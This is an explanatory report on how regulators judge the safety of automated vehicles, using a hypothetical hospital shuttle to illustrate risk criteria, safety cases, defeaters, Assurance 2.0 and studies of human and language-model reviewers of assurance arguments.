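- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British safety law. A company must take every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
- **At least as good as the existing system** is a French railway principle, known by its French initials as GAMAB. The new system's overall risk must be no higher than that of a comparable system already in use.
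- **Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)**, from German railway engineering, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, traditionally put at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵. Death rates among European children have since fallen well below the traditional figure, which makes the limit more generous than it was.
- **Positive risk balance** requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. A German government ethics commission adopted this idea in 2017.

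Suppose the hospital replaces its human-driven minibuses with the shuttle. Of the 5,000 people who regularly use the site, 250 use wheelchairs. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern follows from a detector that misses far more wheelchair users than other pedestrians.

| | Expected deaths per year, minibuses | Expected deaths per year, shuttle | Yearly risk per person, shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
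| 250 wheelchair users | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4,750 others | 0.0095 | 0.0010 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everyone | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The shuttle meets the positive risk balance because it reduces expected deaths by 40%. It fails MEM because the risk to each wheelchair user is twice the limit, and ten times their risk with the minibuses. The results differ because a risk balance adds up harm across everyone, while MEM limits the risk to an individual. Applying MEM to the average person on the site would hide the problem, since that person's risk of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ is well below the limit.

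ALARP requires the hospital to compare the cost of further safety measures with the harm they would prevent. Suppose an extra short-range sensor would prevent nine-tenths of the wheelchair users' deaths, or 0.045 deaths over ten years. At £2 million per prevented death, that benefit is worth £90,000. If the sensor costs £10,000, ALARP requires the hospital to fit it, even though the shuttle already satisfies the risk balance. With the sensor, the shuttle would also pass MEM.

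The result also depends on which harms count. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), which proposes a risk framework for low-speed automated vehicles like the shuttle, includes harms that a comparison of crash rates would leave out. Hard braking, doors and fire can harm passengers, and medical emergencies and assaults on board could turn out worse without a driver.

### Britain, shipping and the United States

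Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer through their use. The shuttle would help make roads safer but would probably be less safe than a careful and competent driver. The Act also makes a named organisation responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it creates criminal offences for giving false safety information or withholding it, which is close to what happened at Cruise.

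The Act is not yet fully in operation. In July, Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* that the government still had to develop secondary legislation and guidance on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The government aims to finish this work in the second half of 2027. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for approval and the Act to provide the wider legal regime.

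The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, made audited safety management compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and some other vessels in 1998. It did so after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 because the crew had left its bow doors open. Investigators faulted the company's management as well as the crew. The IMO's code for autonomous ships builds on this approach. It mostly sets goals rather than prescribing detailed designs, and covers the conditions in which a ship may operate autonomously and the fallback state it must reach if something goes wrong. Each ship must still have a human master, who may be ashore.

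Under the IMO's 2025 timetable, a voluntary code for autonomous ships was due in May 2026. A mandatory code should follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, so in late 2026 no international rule requires these ships to follow the code.

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme that would have included independent assessments of safety cases and safety management. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026.

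The UN approach is difficult to copy in the US because federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective. A limit on stopping distance meets that requirement more easily than an argument about unreasonable risk. Sidley considered it almost certain that the US would not adopt the UN text as regulation, although companies might follow it to sell abroad. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current state-by-state rules. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

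### Can authorities judge a safety case?

A regulator's engineers who are used to measuring stopping distances may not be able to tell whether a neural network's training data are adequate. The manufacturer will usually have more specialists than the regulator and know its system much better. A regulator without the necessary skills might approve a well-written case for a poor system, or delay a good system because nobody on its staff understands it.

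Mutual recognition makes this more serious. A manufacturer can apply to one authority and then sell in every country that applies the regulation, so it may prefer the least demanding authority. Regulation No. 185 has a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether the paragraph applied to authorities that receive approvals from elsewhere, the British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant them. This avoids making every small country hire a team of specialists, but a receiving authority may then be unable to recognise a bad approval.

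WP.29 responds partly with that competence requirement and partly with help in meeting it. Authorities can use specialist technical services. The chair of the working party on automated vehicles also proposed workshops on applying the rules, similar to earlier ones on the UN's cybersecurity regulation. Common guidance should also make authorities' judgements more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that still needed restructuring before the working party's September meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a successor to the drafting group is due to discuss the guidance, safety cases and end-to-end systems in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

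An authority doesn't need all of the manufacturer's expertise to check whether the claims agree with the test results, choose its own confirmatory tests and withhold approval until the manufacturer explains a discrepancy. These measures are a good defence against a careless safety case, but a much weaker one against a hazard that the manufacturer has overlooked, because the assessor would have to think of it independently.

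## Do safety cases give justified confidence?

Nearly all of these frameworks require someone to read a safety case and decide whether to believe it. Safety engineers disagree about how much confidence a safety case should give. Critics often cite a British military aircraft that caught fire about 18 months after engineers finished its safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, stressed in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that enemy fire played no part. According to the summary of the inquiry's conclusions in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a fuel tank had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, the fuel had ignited on a hot pipe, and design flaws from 1969, 1979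 and 1989 had all contributed.

BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work had cost more than £400,000. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes him blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

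That assumption was weak. By the formula for failure-free testing, even 30 years without a catastrophic fire would give 95% confidence only that the fleet's average rate was no more than about one every ten years. The newest design flaw was only 12 years old when work on the safety case began, which weakens the limit to one every four years.

Haddon-Cave did not reject safety cases. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his conclusion that a safety case written with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Critics and defenders of safety cases can therefore both cite the accident. It shows that a large, expensive safety case with an independent adviser can miss a fatal hazard, but one accident can't show how often this happens or how many hazards other safety cases have caught.

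### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson of MIT is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists her objections, starting with confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. If the hospital shuttle's developers have to support the claim that their detector finds wheelchair users, they will naturally collect pictures in which it does. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

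Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't also badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. The question is fair, since an engineer checking a design against a standard may also expect it to pass, but this is only a reason to think that other methods may share the problem.

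No available results settle the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have all worked on York's guidance, reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Their main defence is that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost either.

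Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives in DO-178C at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Software at the lower levels must therefore deserve less confidence, but the standard provides no measure of how much less. Pointing out this gap defends safety cases by putting them on an equal footing with prescriptive standards, but it doesn't show that safety cases work.

A written argument has one clear advantage over a checklist, which is that readers can challenge its reasoning, provided they look for objections. If the shuttle's developers tick a box marked "detector tested", a reader learns very little. In a safety case they have to connect the test to a claim, and a reader can then ask why tests in July should be evidence about November. The people working on the Nimrod could have written "The aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years", and somebody might have objected.

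### Recording doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes eliminative argumentation, a method in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify and eliminate doubts. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, and an undermining defeater is a reason why the evidence may be wrong. With an undercutting defeater, the evidence may be right, but the claim doesn't follow from it.

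Suppose the shuttle's safety case contains the claim "The detector misses at most one wheelchair user in 100." The evidence is a test in which it missed none in 1,000 images. A reviewer records two defeaters:

- **Undermining:** "The 1,000 images show only 40 people." Pictures of the same person in the same light are not independent, so the test is worth about 40 trials. The upper limit at 95% confidence is then about one miss in 13, not one in 300.
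- **Undercutting:** "All the images show dry roads in daylight." The test results may be correct, but they are not evidence about a wet evening.

The developers cannot refute either doubt, so they change the test, the claim and the way the shuttle drives.

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most one wheelchair user in 100 | In daylight on dry roads, the detector misses at most one wheelchair user in 100 (95% confidence) |
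| Evidence | No misses in 1,000 images | No misses in 300 encounters, each with a different wheelchair user |
| Other conditions | Not mentioned | After dark or on wet roads, the shuttle drives at 5 km/h and relies on a short-range sensor |
| Remaining doubt | None recorded | New types of wheelchair may look different, so the operator keeps counting misses |

The repaired claim is narrower but much better supported. It depends on a new claim that the shuttle can recognise a wet road, and a reviewer can challenge that claim too.

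Developers can sometimes resolve a doubt without making changes. If a reviewer suspects that the labels are wrong, for example, an independent check may show that they are right. Developers may also accept a doubt as a residual risk, but only if they can show that the risk is negligible.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, or defeater. Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria from 46 papers, including who found the defeater, which version of the system it affects, why it matters and what risk remains after the response. In their example of a small drone (sUAS), the claim "The sUAS can safely fly in current wind conditions" has a defeater about unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. A card would help a later team see whether the response still works for a lighter drone. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have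 not yet run user studies.

Practice varies on whether a resolved defeater should stay in the argument, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an interview study, lists as an open question. Gohar and colleagues favour keeping the discussion, because rejected objections can be as informative as accepted ones. This seems right for learned components, since retraining can bring an old problem back.

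### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have built the search for defeaters into a complete method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) observes that conventional assurance cases have worked well for traditional systems but work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The method keeps the usual tree of claims and evidence but has stricter rules for connecting them.

Each step of the argument has a parent claim, one or more subclaims that support it and, usually, a sideclaim. The sideclaim contains the conditions under which the step is valid. For the shuttle, one step might look like this:

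- **Parent claim:** The shuttle is safe for wheelchair users in all permitted conditions.
- **Subclaim:** It is safe for them at normal speed in daylight on dry roads.
- **Subclaim:** It is safe for them at 5 km/h in all other permitted conditions.
- **Sideclaim:** It always recognises which conditions apply and chooses the right speed.

If the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, the parent claim must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate out the sideclaims because they are often the main source of remaining doubt.

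The developers also present evidence in two steps, first stating what they measured (no misses in 300 encounters) and then what they infer from it (at most one miss in 100 in service). They have to justify the inference separately, and an undercutting defeater would be a reason to doubt it.

Assessors can judge how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one by comparing how probable the evidence would be in each case. Suppose the detector misses either one wheelchair user in 1,000 or one in 50. Completing 40 trials without a miss is only about twice as likely at the lower miss rate, so it does little to show which rate is correct, whereas completing 300 without a miss is about 320 times as likely.

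Reviewers then look for defeaters, and may build a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion. This gives somebody the job of showing that the shuttle is unsafe, which responds directly to Leveson's objection. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion, which is a demanding standard for a vehicle on open roads. For rare events, it is often very hard even to show that a residual doubt poses negligible risk.

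SACE puts the same conditions in a separate confidence argument, attached to the main one at assurance claim points. The shuttle's developers would claim in the main argument that the detector misses at most one wheelchair user in 100. In the confidence argument, they would explain why the 300 people in the test resemble the hospital's patients and why the labels are correct. This keeps the main argument short and easy to follow, but a hurried reader may skip the confidence argument, which contains most of the doubt.

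### Can a number express the confidence?

A regulator might want a figure, such as 95%, for how much confidence a safety case deserves. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways of calculating such a figure. They found examples in which nine gave implausible results. They had no suitable worked example to adapt for the other three.

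Averaging the confidence in subclaims can raise overall confidence without new evidence. If two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the developers split the stronger subclaim into ten parts and give each part 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. With another technique, calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%.

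Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques works in practice. In a survey about one of them, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. But the experts had only watched a presentation, so the survey didn't test the technique's accuracy.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since abandoned their earlier formulas for general use. These multiplied the confidence in each claim or added up the doubts, so an argument with 20 claims at 99% each scored about 80%, even if several claims covered the same concern in different ways. Their new method accounts for how the claims relate and multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. In the hazard-list example, the other claims together have 90% confidence, so the total is 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%. If confidence in the list were 0.01%, assessors would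 reject the argument before calculating anything.

Checking the logic first prevents the worst results, but assessors still have to decide how certain a claim must be to count as true. Confidence of 85% is evidently enough, and 0.01% is not. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to its users.

Numbers can still show which doubts matter. Suppose the shuttle's developers are 95% confident in an argument that it causes 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, and would expect 10⁻⁵ if the argument were wrong. The overall estimate is:

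0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The 5% doubt accounts for more than four-fifths of the risk, so the developers would gain more by reducing that doubt than by improving a shuttle that already works as they claim. But both the 5% and the 10⁻⁵ are judgements, so the result is no more reliable than they are.

### Causal models and stated uncertainty

Developers also need to know how a doubt about one part affects the rest of the system. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the University of York, proposes a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model uses causal links and probabilities to describe the environment and the system's internal state. Engineers could use it to trace hazards, derive requirements and adjust safety limits to the context.

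Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 37 people in 10,000 in the evening but only 12 during the day. Low sun could be the cause, but so could the crowds at the end of visiting hours, and a table of miss rates by time of day cannot distinguish the two. The operator could test them by reversing the route so that the shuttle drives away from the sun. If glare is the cause, the evening rate should fall to about 12, but if crowding is the cause, it should stay near 37. The University of York similarly argues that the world models robots learn from data have improved prediction and planning, but that safety-critical uses also need causal reasoning and explicit assumptions.

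A related proposal is "reflective" assurance, in which developers state the uncertainty that remains in their own safety case. The shuttle's developers might write that glare is the probable cause, that they have tested this on only one route, and that they will withdraw the claim if the evening rate stays above 20. This would be more useful to a regulator than a plain statement that the detector is acceptable. But developers can model only the causes they think of and state only the uncertainty they recognise. The Nimrod's engineers would probably have stated very little uncertainty, because they already thought the aircraft was safe.

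### How well do reviewers find flaws?

All these remedies depend on reviewers' judgement, which is not very consistent. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same step again, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Experienced assessors might do better, but the few studies of experts are not reassuring either.

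One such study, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), began with 171 defeaters that a language model wrote for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. About 52% of the defeaters contained concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

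Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two safety experts' ratings of these defeaters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. It was lowest for ratings of how well the cruise-control defeaters explained why the problem mattered. The experts agreed on 42 of those 75 ratings, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

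Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters and report an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.84. The software learned from ratings the experts had agreed on, so it may be more consistent than they are, but it would repeat any mistake they shared.

Viger also gave the defeater generator to eight practitioners who were developing safety cases, and they adopted about 32% of its suggestions. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone found about 30%, so the two were complementary. Viger argues that a mistaken suggestion creates false doubt, which is safer than false confidence. This is mostly true, but investigating false doubts leaves engineers less time for real ones.

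Reviewing a complete safety case is harder. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four assurance cases against four criteria, using three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews. One model correctly reported that the safety case for an infusion pump offered no support for the claim that the pump prevents overdoses. But all four models sometimes invented details, such as nonexistent parts of the argument. Their scores agreed little better than chance, and often worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

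Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on such uses. Eight studied effectiveness, but in their view none demonstrated it. In one study, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, but the published answers may have been in its training data. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing the models with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers.

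Automation may also remove some of the benefit of writing a safety case. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them. The shuttle's developers may realise that 300 encounters are too few if they have to explain why that number is enough, but if a model writes the explanation, they may only check that it reads well.

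Careful human review is possible but labor-intensive. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers spent about four person-months applying Assurance 2.0 to one published safety case, and found unresolved defeaters and other substantial concerns.

A better test would use safety cases with known flaws. Researchers could take a sound case for a real system and plant errors in it, such as a missing hazard or a test run under the wrong conditions. They could then give the altered case to experts, experts with a checklist, and language models, and count how many errors each group found and how many false alarms it raised. To test Leveson's objection, they could ask half of the experts to confirm that the system is safe and the other half to show that it isn't.
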